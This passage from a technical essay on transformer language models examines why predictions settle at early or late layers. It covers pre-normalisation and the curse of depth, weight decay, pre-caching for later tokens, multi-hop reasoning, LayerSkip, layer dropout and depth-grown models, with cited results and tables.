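This explains much of what the logit lens shows, including easy answers that settle well before the final layer and hard ones that change in the last layers. The explanation doesn't require a reward for settling early, because in the sum above, a reduction of 1 in the loss counts the same whether block 5 or block 50 makes it.

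The two views are partly compatible, since small refinements also produce short gradient paths. Researchers have not settled on either. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) still lists the ensemble view as one of several explanations of residual connections, along with the ideas that they make it easy for a block to do nothing and that a deep network approximates a differential equation.

### Why late transformer layers start out weak

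Normalisation does give transformers a bias about layer position. Most current language models use pre-normalisation, in which each layer normalises its own input and nothing normalises the stream itself until the end. After $l$ unrelated updates of length 1, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{l}$, as explained in the section on removing layers. Normalising a long vector shrinks any change to it. A small change that would noticeably turn a stream of length 1 would barely turn one of length 8.

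In the path model, $r$ then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{l}$ instead of being the same for every layer. If we set $r_l = 1/\sqrt{l}$ for illustration, paths through layer $l$ carry a share $1/(1+\sqrt{l})$ of the gradient, which is a half for layer 1, a third for layer 4 and a ninth for layer 64. In a 64-layer model, the average path would go through about seven of the lower 32 layers and four of the upper 32. Doubling the model to 128 layers would lengthen the average path only from 11 layers to 17, much as Abdi and Nahavandi suggested for image networks.

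Each layer still adds a vector of length 1 to the final sum, whether it comes first or last, so the late layers' direct effect on the output is not reduced. Early layers have an advantage because they also change the input to every later layer. Csordás and colleagues found much the same pattern when they skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B.

A late layer can overcome its disadvantage by writing larger updates, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reports experiments in which outputs grow with depth. Regularisation keeps the weights small, so the growth probably comes from the learned scaling factors in the normalisation.

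### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) attributes the weakness of late layers to pre-normalisation. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is the identity matrix plus a term that shrinks as the variance of the residual stream grows. When the variance is very large, the layer passes its input on almost unchanged. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance in the last layer reached 175 during 10,000 training steps, while in the lower layers it stayed fairly steady.

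The paper's summary calls this growth exponential, but the proof only places it somewhere between linear and exponential. The paper's own formula for the variance amounts to

$$\sigma_{l+1}^2 \approx \sigma_l^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_l}\right) = \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_l$$

which grows roughly as $l^2/4$. Late layers would then weaken steadily with depth but would not shut down. Most of the growth in the 130-million-parameter model came after the first 2,000 steps, so some of it may even be a sign of late layers writing larger updates to make themselves count.

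In the paper's most useful experiment, Sun and colleagues trained two versions of the 130-million-parameter model that differed only in whether they used pre-normalisation or post-normalisation. Post-normalisation, the older design, normalises the stream after every addition. If each update is as long as the stream it joins, this halves the squared length of every earlier contribution. After ten layers, a contribution's squared length is down to about a thousandth, so the early layers should have the least influence. With pre-normalisation, the researchers could remove almost any single layer after the first with little loss of performance, whereas with post-normalisation the early layers were dispensable and the deeper ones mattered. BERT-Large, which uses post-normalisation, showed the same reversal when compared with Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models.

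Both small models learned by gradient descent on the same next-token loss. In the paper's main comparison at this size, they had similar perplexities, 26.73 for pre-normalisation and 26.95 for post-normalisation. Yet changing the normalisation moved the important layers to the other end of the stack, which should not have happened if gradient descent favoured finishing early in any architecture. The removal test is rough, though. It used multiple-choice science questions, and a pre-normalised model nearly twice the size scored only 40 per cent on them after fine-tuning, so the smaller models had little accuracy to lose.

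Late layers can still be useful despite the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* counts a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raises the loss by more than 10 per cent. Models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers had 12, 13, 15 and 18 effective ones, and perplexity fell slightly with each increase in depth. The 20 extra layers added only six effective ones, but they would have added none if the model needed only a fixed number of layers. The paper also finds that stronger weight decay is associated with lower variance and more effective layers. So although weight decay makes it harder for late layers to produce large updates, it also keeps the residual stream smaller, so an update of a given size changes it more.

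### A remedy that may work backwards

Sun and colleagues propose fixing the problem with LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. It kept the last layer's variance to about 25 and lowered perplexity at every model size they tried, from 26.73 to 25.76 in the smallest model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, removing late layers did more damage than it did without the scaling, which suggests that those layers had become more useful.

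*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports the opposite effect on depth in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on far more text. With LayerNorm Scaling, these models did more of their work in early layers than the ordinary versions did, and their tuned-lens predictions matched their final predictions at earlier layers. The paper suggests that the method's benefit may fade with scale.

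A rough calculation suggests why scaling could backfire. If a layer's update is proportional to its normalised input, layer 64 starts out adding a vector of length 1/8 to a stream of length

$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{64}} \approx 2.2$$

With LayerNorm Scaling, the update is about 6 per cent as long as the stream, compared with 12.5 per cent without it. Late layers therefore start at an even greater disadvantage, which training has to make up for. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512.

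The 1.7-billion-parameter models are the most informative about early settling. LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the architecture, made their predictions settle in lower layers and barely changed their loss on new text, which was 1.97, against 1.96 for the ordinary version.

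## What the training objective itself rewards

The training objective, like the architecture, could affect the layer at which predictions settle. It usually consists of the next-token loss and weight decay. Neither includes a term for depth, but either could indirectly reward settling on an answer in an early layer.

### Weight decay

*Interpreting GPT* argues that weight decay spreads a computation over many layers. Whether this is true depends on how the size of an update grows with the weights that produce it.

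Suppose a block's output scales as the $p$-th power of its weights, so that doubling all of them multiplies the output by $2^p$. An update of size $a$ then needs weights of size about $a^{1/p}$, which cost about $a^{2/p}$. If $L$ layers each write a piece of size $a/L$ in the same direction, the total cost is

$$L\left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^{2/p} = L^{1-2/p}\,a^{2/p}$$

The table gives the cost of an update of size 1.

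| $p$ | A block that behaves roughly this way | Cost in one layer | Cost split over eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single trainable matrix | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | An MLP with two matrices, as in GPT-2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A gated MLP with three matrices, as in Llama | 1 | 2 |

nostalgebraist's argument holds when $p = 1$. In GPT-2's MLPs, the input passes through two matrices in turn, so doubling both roughly quadruples the output and weight decay is neutral. A gated MLP multiplies the outputs of two matrices together before applying a third, so there weight decay favours doing the whole job in one layer.

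The derivation assumes that the matrices within a block are about the same size, which weight decay encourages. It also assumes that the penalty is a plain sum of squares, but most developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient and not its decay, so the trade-off differs from one weight to another. Finally, it assumes that the layers' updates point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, each must have length $a/\sqrt{L}$ for the total to have length $a$, and the penalty becomes $L^{1-1/p}\,a^{2/p}$. Spreading the total update over more layers then leaves the penalty unchanged at $p = 1$ and increases it at $p = 2$ or 3. Neighbouring layers in Pythia write in largely unrelated directions, so weight decay is probably a weaker reason for gradual change than nostalgebraist thought.

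None of these cases favours early layers over late ones. With $p = 3$, the formula gives its lowest value when one layer does everything, but it doesn't include the layer's position, so the value is the same whether that is layer 3 or layer 30.

*interpreting GPT* also describes a constraint that does depend on a layer's position. The residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one, so the more layers the model uses for the first, the fewer it has left for the second. This limits how late the model can finish working on the current token, and the loss creates other limits of this kind.

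### Results that later tokens can use

When a useful result appears in the residual stream after layer $l$, later positions can read it only from layer $l+1$ upwards. In a 32-layer model, later tokens have 22 layers in which to use a result that is ready after layer 10, but only four if it is ready after layer 28. The loss on later tokens could therefore reward an earlier position for computing useful results in early layers.

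Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether models prepare information in this way. They distinguish pre-caching, where a model computes something at one position only because later positions will need it, from breadcrumbs, where whatever helps with the current token happens to help later as well. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights that the model uses at position $i$, the gradient is

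$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Later losses shape earlier computation through the terms with $j > i$. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the model became.

They first built a task that needs advance computation. At each position, a two-layer model receives a random number $x$ and a switch. The model has to output $x$ if the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A single layer struggles to compute ten sines at once, so it is better to compute each sine at its own position in layer 1 and add them up in layer 2. Ordinary training produced this solution even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, which leaves about 90 per cent of the sines unused. The ordinary model's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and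 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes detected each sine in the stream after layer 1, the only layer that could compute it in time for later positions to read.

Ordinary text seems to need much less preparation. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version without access to earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that didn't have to prepare for later tokens, because a separate, frozen model supplied the vectors for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02. In Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion. Those runs started from models already trained in the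 ordinary way, so switching methods may have caused some of the gap.

A newer test found a much larger gap. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap may be larger partly because of where they block the gradient. By their description, they block it after computing the keys and values, so later tokens can't train the matrices that produce them. Wu and colleagues block it before those matrices, so the matrices can still learn what later tokens need to find. Without that training signal, attention would work less well even if the model had nothing to prepare for later tokens.

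Rofin and colleagues also studied individual features in Gemma 2 2B, a trained language model. Features whose removal most affected later tokens, relative to the next one, tended to contribute less to a readout that predicts tokens further ahead. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. In a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, they found that squares irrelevant to the next move were harder to read from the residual stream than relevant ones, and the difference grew with depth. The upper layers therefore seem to be used mainly for the current prediction.

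That fits the findings of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. Replacing the vectors of earlier tokens with random ones did little harm in the final 30 to 50 per cent of the layers but could reduce performance to chance in earlier layers. In a question about the capital of Italy, they also replaced the vector for "Italy" with one for "France". The model answered "Paris" when they did this in the lower two-thirds of the layers, but "Rome" when they did it in the top third, because the last token had already collected the information needed for the answer.

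Training gives some reward for making information available early, because later positions benefit from early access to information such as facts about France. This reward hardly applies to the next-token prediction itself. After "The capital of France is", the next position receives the token "Paris" as its input whether the previous position had settled on it by layer 10 or only at layer 32.

Transformers could also benefit from early work on tokens further ahead, and how much of this a model does depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the computation before the output mostly concerns the next few tokens when the text follows a formal grammar, but reaches further ahead when the task is to find a path. *LightMTP* (2026), which adds a training objective for later tokens, reports that pushing a model to anticipate more eventually makes its next-token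 predictions worse, at least at the scale it tested.

### Questions with two steps

A model has to settle an answer sooner when a second answer depends on it. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, before it can find Yoko Ono. Unless it writes down the first answer, it has to do both steps in one pass through the layers.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layer where each step happens. They inserted vectors from the model into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what each vector represents. On questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, on average the bridge entity first became readable at the end of "Imagine" at layer 7.7, and the final answer at the last token at layer 16.9.

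They then compared these cases with questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second. To test this, they used back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there, giving it another chance to use the lower layers. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers that back-patching at the last token could correct.

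| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable, correct answers | Bridge entity first readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62 |

The timing evidence is mixed. The bridge entity appears later in wrong answers in four of the six models, but the delay reaches three layers only in LLaMA 3 8B. Back-patching is better evidence, although its percentages rest on a lenient criterion. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs.

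*Back Attention* (2025) partly supports their explanation. In the model it examines, layers 20 to 31 store the facts that link an entity and a relation to an answer. In failed two-step questions, information about the bridge entity reaches the last token at around layer 28, where it can activate only the facts stored in the top few layers. But *Back Attention* also finds that this late information causes failures in a different way, by raising the score of the bridge entity itself, so the model may answer "John Lennon".

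Not every model works through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used a similar readout on questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token, while the first bridge entity first became readable at layer 5.6, at the subject of the question. They did not see this reversed order with two-step questions. They suggest that the model recalls likely answers from the wording of the whole question and selects among them in deeper layers. However, first appearance is a weak criterion, as it was with the logit lens, and the final answer became much more readable in the deeper layers. A deadline for the first step therefore matters only to the extent that the model uses that step's result.

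### Where the steps form during training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, watched a two-step computation develop. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts linking 2,000 entities and on questions that combine two of the facts. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but until then it got at most 9.2 per cent of new two-step questions right. Its accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 50 times as much training. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

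In the finished model, the first five layers find the bridge entity and the last three look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when grokking began, but it had little effect on the answer. As its effect grew, the residual stream at layer 5 in the last position came to look more like the unprocessed second relation, as if the model had learned to process that relation only in the upper layers. In this model, further training seems to have moved computation into late layers.

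Wang and colleagues explain the change by how many facts each solution has to store. The version they analysed had 40,000 single facts and 342,000 two-step training questions, nine for every single fact that could appear in them. Memorising everything takes 382,000 entries. The two-step solution takes at most 80,000, because it needs only the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy of some of them in the upper layers. Weight decay favours the smaller store, and stronger weight decay did speed up grokking. In this case, then, weight decay favours two successive lookups over one, which is the opposite of a preference for shallow computation.

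The link may not always hold. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a model can grok without using such a two-step circuit and can acquire the circuit without grokking. But *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also finds that stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights substantially improve two-step accuracy on unfamiliar combinations.

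Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with a similar eight-layer model and checked at several stages of training which layer the bridge entity became readable in. That layer changed during early memorisation and then stayed the same. If training rewarded finishing earlier for its own sake, we would expect the first step to keep moving to earlier layers, from layer 5 to 4 or 3. A small shift could go unnoticed in a model with only eight layers, but this is about as direct a test as the published work offers.

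Their model also suggests how a deadline could make easy answers settle early. When it answered a question about a single fact, the answer was already present at layer 5, and the remaining layers did little more than apply a linear map to it. The model uses the same lower layers to look up a fact whether the fact is the whole answer or only the first step of a longer question. If longer questions force the lookup into the lower layers, short questions get early answers as a side effect. Training the same network only on single facts would test this, since the lookup should then be able to happen in higher layers.

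Some facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-step question. The model could use these facts in the first step but not in the second, because its upper layers had no copy of them. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. Accuracy then rose from near chance to 97 per cent on new questions whose second step used such a fact, and to 84 per cent when both steps did. Wang and colleagues had also found that sharing weights helped. If the model can look up any fact in either half of its layers, there is less need for the first step to finish early.

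### A deadline is not a charge

In all these cases, a step that others depend on must finish early enough to leave them the layers they need. If the second step needs $s$ layers in a model with $L$ layers, the first must finish by layer $L - s$. In a 32-layer model where the second step takes 12 layers, the first must finish by layer 20, and finishing at layer 8 instead doesn't lower the loss any further. No later step depends on the final answer, so it only has to be ready by the last layer.

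In practice the limit won't be sharp, because questions differ in how many layers they need after the first step. Moving that step from layer 20 to layer 15 might help with a few questions that have many steps and make no difference to the rest. The pressure to move it earlier therefore weakens gradually as more questions fit in the remaining layers. It is strongest in shallow networks and on questions with many steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on questions with two, three and four steps. They found that the number of layers required grows linearly with the number of steps, while the training data required grows exponentially.

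This pressure probably doesn't shape much of ordinary pretraining, because models need so much data to learn to take two steps in a single pass. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that required following a link from one person to another and then giving the second person's birth year. Without any distracting text, every model scored within five points of guessing except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which had trained on a trillion tokens. Text that rewards taking two steps in a single pass may be too rare, or the skill too hard to learn from it, for this pressure to explain why so many everyday predictions are readable in early layers.

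### What late layers add

If the top token is already right by layer 20, the loss still rewards the upper layers for improving its probability. Suppose that in contexts like this one, "Paris" is the next word 80 per cent of the time and "Lyon" is the next word otherwise. A model that gives "Paris" a probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1-q)$$

The expected loss is 0.59 nats at $q = 0.6$, reaches its minimum of 0.50 at $q = 0.8$, and rises to 0.64 at $q = 0.95$. "Paris" is the top token in all three cases, so the answer has settled by top-token agreement. A later layer can still reduce the loss by 0.09 nats by making the underconfident prediction more confident, or by 0.14 by making the overconfident one less so. Both changes improve calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. These reductions are small compared with those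 from finding the right word, since raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 6.4 nats. But they are possible at a large share of positions, because the next token is uncertain in most text.

Late layers are also well suited to calibration. A layer can't compare "Paris" with "Lyon" until both are in the stream, and a correction near the top changes the input to only a few other layers. Late calibration would explain why skipping a second-half layer of Llama 3.1 70B changed the output without much affecting the layers above. *interpreting GPT* remarks that the probabilities in GPT-2's middle layers may not be perfectly calibrated, but this is weak support because it is an impression from plots of a few texts.

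Weight decay can set a minimum size below which a layer's update isn't worth keeping. Suppose an update of size $a$ lowers the average loss by $ga$ and adds $\lambda a^{2/p}$ to the weight penalty. With $p = 1$, a small enough update always lowers the sum of loss and penalty, because $a^2$ shrinks faster than $a$. With $p = 2$, an update lowers the sum only if $g$ is greater than $\lambda$. With $p = 3$, the smallest updates always add more to the penalty than they remove from the loss, so a layer has to contribute something substantial or nothing. But the penalty counts a layer's weights once, while the model uses them on every token, so a late layer that improves many predictions slightly can still lower the sum.

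## Experiments that change how layers are trained

Researchers can test how strongly the standard training objective favours early answers by adding a term that rewards them. If the standard objective already favours them strongly, the added term should change little. If it barely favours early or late answers, a term with a small weight should make answers settle much earlier with almost no increase in final loss. If good predictions depend on the late layers, answers should settle earlier only with a noticeable increase in loss.

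### LayerSkip

LayerSkip, the method that Elhoushi and colleagues developed for faster text generation, adds two pushes at once. One is layer dropout, also called stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training. Counting the layers from 0 to $L-1$, it skips layer $l$ for a given training sequence with probability

$$p_l = p_{\max}\left(2^{\,l/(L-1)} - 1\right)$$

which is zero for the first layer and $p_{\max}$ for the last. With $p_{\max} = 0.1$, the setting for Llama 2 7B, the last layer misses one sequence in ten and a layer halfway up misses about one in 24. When a model trains from scratch, the rates also start at zero and rise over the run.

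The other push is an exit loss, which, as in CALM, is a weighted average of the losses at different layers. Every exit uses the model's final normalisation and unembedding, so minimising this loss trains the model to be readable by the logit lens. The loss weights grow roughly with the square of depth. In Llama 2 7B, the loss at layer 16 counts about a fifth as much as the loss at layer 32 when both are active.

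Training every exit at every step was slow and lowered accuracy at the last layer, which suggests that the exits compete with the final prediction for the same weights. The researchers therefore switch the exits on in rotation, so that in Llama 2 7B each one is active at one step in eight. In an alternative schedule, they switch the exits on one at a time, from the latest to the earliest, over the first half of training.

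The table compares three models before and after further training with LayerSkip. This training used 52 billion tokens for the Llama 2 models and 419 billion for Llama 3 8B. TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions. Scores for TriviaQA and MMLU are percentages.

| Model | Test | Final layer, before | Final layer, after | Middle layer, before | Middle layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
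| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| | MMLU | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| | TriviaQA | 58.5 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Wikipedia perplexity | 3.97 | 3.98 | 507 | 10.5 |
| | MMLU | 55.2 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| | TriviaQA | 66.2 | 66.3 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia perplexity | 5.63 | 5.38 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| | MMLU | 66.5 | 60.5 | 27.6 | 38.1 |
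| | TriviaQA | 65.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 14.8 |

The middle layers' perplexities changed enormously, but part of that is surely a change of format. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,000. On code, the middle layer of the original Llama 3 8B scores 295,000. Because that is worse than assigning equal probabilities, the unembedding must be decoding the layer's output incorrectly. But in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, extra losses at shallow layers improved early predictions even when each layer had its own linear map. So exit losses do seem to make more information available in earlier layers, though the effect is much smaller than these perplexities suggest.

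Performance at the final layer fell slightly for the Llama 2 models and more for the Llama 3 models. Llama 3 8B lost six points on MMLU, and its GSM8K score fell from 54.2 to 45.0 per cent. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 31.2 to 24.8 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would give. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that the Llama 3 models lost more because their middle layers were much harder to read to begin with. But the original models used for comparison were not trained on the extra text. Some of the loss on MMLU could come from the new mix of data, and some of the improvement in perplexity certainly could.

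The runs from scratch are better controlled. Models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters were each trained on 26 billion tokens, with and without LayerSkip. Early layers again did better with LayerSkip, while the final layer did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others. The comparison is still imperfect because the runs with dropout used learning rates at least twice as high.

On a narrow task, training can move answers to much earlier layers. The researchers fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into a formal notation, counting an answer as correct only if every token matched. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 85.9 per cent with all its layers and zero when it had to exit early. After LayerSkip fine-tuning, it scored 79.4 per cent from layer 12 and 62.9 per cent from layer 6, while its score with all layers was about three points lower than after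 ordinary fine-tuning.

LayerSkip also uses its early exits to draft text, which the remaining layers then check and correct. When Llama 2 7B drafted news summaries from layer 8 of 32, the full model accepted 69 per cent of the drafted tokens. Without checking, the summaries from layer 8 scored only 0.012 on a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 0.079 for the original model. So after training for early exit, the model can predict most tokens a quarter of the way through its layers, but the remaining tokens still matter a great deal to the quality of the summary.

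Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on roughly 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens in separate runs. Without the exit loss or layer dropout, training on more text lowered perplexity at the last layer but drastically raised it at the middle layer. The exit loss prevented this rise, and layer dropout on its own reduced it. The rise agrees with the checkpoint studies, in which the middle layers drift away from the output during training.

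### Layer dropout on its own

An exit loss rewards early answers directly, so it is no great surprise that it produces them. Layer dropout is a subtler intervention, because the only prediction it scores is the one at the top. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, trained language models with dropout and no exit losses. Their recommended rate rises with depth and falls over time:

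$$p_{l,t} = p_{\max}\,\frac{l}{L-1}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T-1}\right)$$

where $t$ is the training step and $T$ the total number of steps. Averaged over layers and steps, this skips a quarter of $p_{\max}$ of the layer computations. When a layer does run, its update is scaled up by $1/(1-p)$, so that the average update stays the same as without dropout.

The controls are much better than in LayerSkip. Models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, 20 tokens per parameter. The team also tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay for different dropout rates on a small model, then scaled the settings up. The ordinary models had the advantage of more computation.

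| Parameters | $p_{\max}$ | Training computation saved | Final loss | Loss when exiting three-quarters of the way up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | – | 1.849 | 3.943 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 15% | 1.836 | 2.329 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | – | 1.732 | 3.834 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 20% | 1.745 | 2.143 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 25% | 1.663 | 1.777 |

In the 1.8-billion-parameter model, dropout lowered the early-exit loss by 1.61 nats and the final loss by 0.013. In the next size up, it lowered the early-exit loss by 1.69 nats and raised the final loss by 0.013. The 8.2-billion-parameter model with dropout had no ordinary model to compare with, but its top quarter of layers improved the loss by only 0.11 nats. Ordinary models did sharply worse if they exited even one layer early.

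Differences of format could again explain this result. The researchers froze some smaller models, added a transformer layer at each exit and trained that layer to match the model's final output. A layer that large should be able to undo most differences of format. Models trained with dropout still had lower early-exit losses at all three sizes tested, so their lower layers probably hold more of the answer.

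Which layers the dropout hits matters too. Another version skips only every second layer, at a constant rate. Models trained this way tolerate the removal of scattered layers especially well, but they are no better than ordinary models at exiting early. With 906 million parameters and a 20 per cent saving in computation, the alternating version reached a final loss of 2.004, and a version with rates rising towards the top reached 1.998. For practical purposes the next-token loss can't tell these models apart, though only one of them can do without its top layers. (Both were a little worse than the ordinary model, at 1.953.)

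The early exits remain good even though the dropout rate falls to zero by the end of training. *Don't Drop Dropout* interprets this as a lasting benefit of early exposure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rate is still half its maximum at the midpoint and reaches zero only at the last step. Testing whether ordinary training would undo the effect would require training for a long time afterward without dropout.

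### Penalising the jump at the last layer

The other interventions set out to make the model use its depth more evenly. Shibata and colleagues tried to do this by penalising the jump at the last layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \Psi_l, \qquad w_l = \frac{e^{\alpha l}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{\alpha k}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, and the displacement $\Psi_l$ measures how far layer $l$ turns the residual stream. With $\alpha = 1$, the top three layers account for about 63, 23 and 9 per cent of the penalty. A simpler version that penalised only the last layer just moved the jump to the layer before it.

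They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with $\lambda = 1$. In the largest model, the penalty reduced the turn at the last layer from about 32 degrees to 5, and most of the lower layers turned the stream slightly more than without it. The last column gives the average score on nine benchmarks, with $\alpha = 1$ for the penalised models.

| Parameters | Layers | Jump rate at the last layer, without → with penalty | Average score (%), without → with penalty |
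|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 12 | 7.24 → 0 | 47.5 → 48.5 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 5.42 → 0 | 55.8 → 56.2 |
| 3.4 billion | 30 | 5.21 → 0 | 60.2 → 60.8 |

The penalised and control models were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, and training took practically the same time, though the largest penalised model needed 36 per cent more memory. The improvement is less certain. When the researchers repeated the smallest comparison with ten random seeds, the average gain was 0.41 points, and the penalised model did worse in three of the ten. After instruction tuning, a GPT-4 judge gave the largest penalised model an average score of 4.67, compared with 4.28 for its control, and that gain held across five seeds. But those seeds varied only the tuning, so all five comparisons used the same two pretrained models.

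The penalty made the answer readable earlier, even though it gives the middle layers more to do. In all three model sizes, reading the prediction directly from any intermediate layer gave a lower loss with the penalty than without it. The penalty lets the last few layers turn the stream only slightly, so the stream has to point the right way before it reaches them. The result may therefore mostly reflect a change in format rather than an earlier answer, and a tuned lens would be needed to find out.

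### Growing a model from the middle

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* provides the clearest case of answers moving to later layers. Its models start with four layers and gain four more in the middle at each stage. The new layers start as exact copies of existing ones, with the optimiser's record of recent gradients copied too, and then diverge during training.

The two recipes differ in which layers they copy. In a model with layers 1 to 8, the older recipe, MIDAS, copies a whole block of four layers, giving 1–2–3–4–1–2–3–4–5–6–7–8. The paper's own recipe, LIDAS, copies the middle four layers, giving 1–2–3–4–5–6–3–4–5–6–7–8. Each training stage lasts longer than the one before. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reaches its full 24 layers after about 121,000 of its 200,000 steps, then trains like an ordinary model.

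All the 1.7-billion-parameter models in the table were trained on the same 400 billion tokens. The grown models needed about 23 per cent less computation because they were shallower for much of the run. The table also includes LayerNorm Scaling, which had the opposite of its intended effect on late layers in these models. The reasoning primitives are small synthetic tasks, such as reading a list of assignments like "o=23, k=3, t=13" and giving the value of o.

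| Training | Loss on new text | Maths word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) | Use of late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 | – |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 | Less than ordinary |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 | More than ordinary |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 | More than ordinary |
| LayerNorm Scaling with LIDAS | 1.96 | 17.3 | 43.3 | More than with LayerNorm Scaling alone |

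The paper measured this with a tuned lens, so a format mismatch is a less likely explanation than in the LayerSkip results. On a variable-assignment task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while both grown models kept improving up to layer 24. On maths problems, the grown models' top five tokens at late layers also overlapped less with their final top five than the ordinary model's did. In the smaller models, with 360 million parameters, results on the same tests were more mixed and depended on the task.

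It is not clear that settling answers in later layers improves reasoning. LayerNorm Scaling made predictions approach their final form earlier, yet it raised the score on reasoning primitives by almost ten points, while lowering the score on word problems. Besides changing the timing, growth leaves the model with repeated blocks of similar layers, which could help on tasks that apply the same operation several times. Extra training on mathematical text also reduced LIDAS's lead over the ordinary model on word problems from 4.8 points to 1.3.

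The grown models trained at their full depth of 24 layers, with the usual loss, for 39 per cent of the steps, or over 150 billion tokens. If gradient descent favoured early answers at all strongly, that was plenty of time to move them down to the layers where the ordinary model settles its answers. The grown models still settled theirs later, which suggests that training does not strongly reward early answers. One possible reason is that the top layers had been producing the final output since the model was much shallower, and nothing in the loss pushed that to change.

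### A shallow valley in the loss

A simple model helps to put a size on all this. Suppose the next-token loss depends on the typical settling layer $s$ like a valley with its lowest point at $s_0$,

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_0 + \tfrac{k}{2}(s - s_0)^2$$

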